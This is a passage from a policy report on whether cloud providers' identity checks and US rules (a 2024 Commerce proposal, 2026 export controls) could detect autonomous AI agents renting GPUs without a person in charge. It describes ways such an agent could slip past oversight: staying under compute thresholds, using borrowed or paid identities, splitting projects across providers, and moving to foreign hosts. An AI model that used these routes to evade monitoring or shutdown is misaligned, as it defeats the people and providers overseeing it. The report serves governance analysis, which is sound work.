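Under Egan and Heim's scheme, a company would have to supply proof of incorporation, its registered address and a list of its directors. The provider would also identify the beneficial owners, who control the company or own at least a quarter of it, and ask for their dates of birth, home addresses and government ID numbers. It would check the answers against official registers. If the customer couldn't explain where its money came from, the provider might report the customer to the government or refuse to serve it. A company run entirely by an AI agent would have difficulty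 answering several of these questions, although it could list a person who plays no part in running it.

The provider would also keep checking how customers use the machines, and would question any customer whose use no longer matched its stated purpose or who bought far more than expected. Heim and colleagues consider identity checks feasible if they are rigorous and focus on customers who use a lot of computing power. Providers can easily shut down an account, and often do, but they can't yet shut down a particular model wherever it runs, because recognizing the model would require access to customers' code or data. After finding one copy of an agent, a provider would therefore need identity and payment records to look for the agent's other accounts.

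Egan and Heim's scheme would miss nearly all agents that pay for their GPUs. They suggest setting the threshold at about the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million, and they exclude the running of finished models. An agent renting eight GPUs at $3 an hour each would spend about $210,000 a year and take nearly 240 years to spend $50 million. Heim and colleagues also focus on scale, estimating that training a model large enough to be reportable under the 2023 US executive order would take around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days.

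Egan and Heim suggest that the US government could combine their scheme with a broader one that requires light checks of ordinary cloud customers and much stricter checks of those above the threshold. An agent with eight GPUs would face only the light checks.

### US rules at the end of 2026

The US has considered such a broad requirement for years. The Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a rule requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers, including small ones. The proposal was meant to carry out a January 2021 executive order aimed at foreign hackers who rent American servers. The rule would also cover foreign companies that resell American cloud capacity.

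The AI law database AGORA listed the rule as not yet enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which summarizes a March 2025 copy. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers* says the rule was still not final in May 2026. VOVE ID is a weak source because it sells identity checks and would profit from the rule, though it has little reason to understate the rule's progress. Even if finalized, the rule would give providers a year to comply and wouldn't require them to verify an agent that used a real American's name.

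US export rules have moved faster, but for a different purpose. In January 2026, the government set conditions for selling certain advanced chips to China. The buyer must use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely, according to the Federal Register.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that a broader export rule took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this threshold at about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. An agent with eight such chips would have about 1% of that, and the rule would concern it only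 if it acted for a company based in one of those countries.

The rule could still lead to more identity checks on ordinary renters. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers come from the listed countries, and treat a refusal to give enough information as a warning sign. The data centre therefore has to know where its customers are based. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) adds that suppliers may also need to know about their customers' customers, because a restricted company could rent through an intermediary. A host that asks everyone these questions might notice a customer with no identifiable owner, but the rule doesn't require it to look for one.

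The rule may also be open to a legal challenge. The Commerce Department had previously advised that its export controls didn't cover providing computing power as a service. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the department's authority to remote access, has not become law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the department has the authority to impose every part of the rule without that legislation.

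### Privacy, borrowed identities and small hosts

Identity checks broad enough to reach a paying agent would also affect many people who have done nothing wrong. Under the 2024 proposal, providers would have to record each foreign customer's name, address, source of payment, phone number and the IP addresses used to access the account. Heim and colleagues note that critics of this broad approach consider it ineffective against hackers, harmful to privacy and bad for American providers' business. Their own proposals avoid most of these objections by covering only the few companies that develop the most powerful AI, but would therefore miss a small agent.

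Some honest customers would give up or fail the check. VOVE ID says that many foreign users drop out when a service asks for government ID and a live face check, unless the process is quick and works well on a phone. If 1% of the 100,000 tenants in the earlier example left, the provider would lose 1,000 customers to screen out at most ten agents. Stored identity records would also attract thieves. Ho opened his accounts with other people's personal details, and records leaked from a provider could give other fraudsters better details to use.

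An agent using a borrowed identity would pass many checks. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that customers can fake much of the information that providers collect about them. Banks investigate risky clients further, sometimes by commissioning reports on a company's real owners. A provider could afford to do this for a few dozen customers who each spend tens of millions of dollars, but not for everyone who rents a single GPU. A live video call would be harder to fake than a form, but a person the agent paid to open the account could take the call.

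A check at sign-up can also go out of date. A developer might open an account in her own name, set up an agent that earns enough to cover its costs, and then lose interest. The provider would still have a verified customer, but nobody would be directing the agent. Asking a person to reconfirm the account every year would help, and it would bother honest customers less than frequent questions about their work. If nobody answered, the provider would still have to decide whether to shut down machines that someone might depend on.

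Egan and Heim expect some customers to split a large project into pieces that fall below the threshold. Bank customers did the same when US law required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. Providers could look for split projects by comparing customer lists, but US competition law may restrict sharing them. Egan and Heim suggest a cryptographic method called private set intersection, which lets two providers find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. The method would help only if the agent used the same identity with both providers.

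Small hosts would be the hardest to include. VOVE ID notes that most AI services for developers let people sign up with an email address and a credit card. A small host also has fewer customers to spread the cost of identity checks over. Egan and Heim designed their threshold partly so that the burden would fall on companies able to bear it, and they warn that strict rules in the US alone could push customers who value privacy towards countries with looser ones. An agent that a large provider had turned away could also move to one of those countries. Solana's validators found new hosts within a few days after Hetzner blocked them, and a paying agent might move as quickly.

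Passing rules wouldn't be enough either. From 1972 to 1985, US regulators didn't enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. The 2024 proposal would leave out foreign hosts that own their GPUs instead of reselling American capacity. The November 2026 rule can reach those hosts through the chips they buy, but its required customer checks are meant to find companies from the listed countries, not accounts that nobody is directing.
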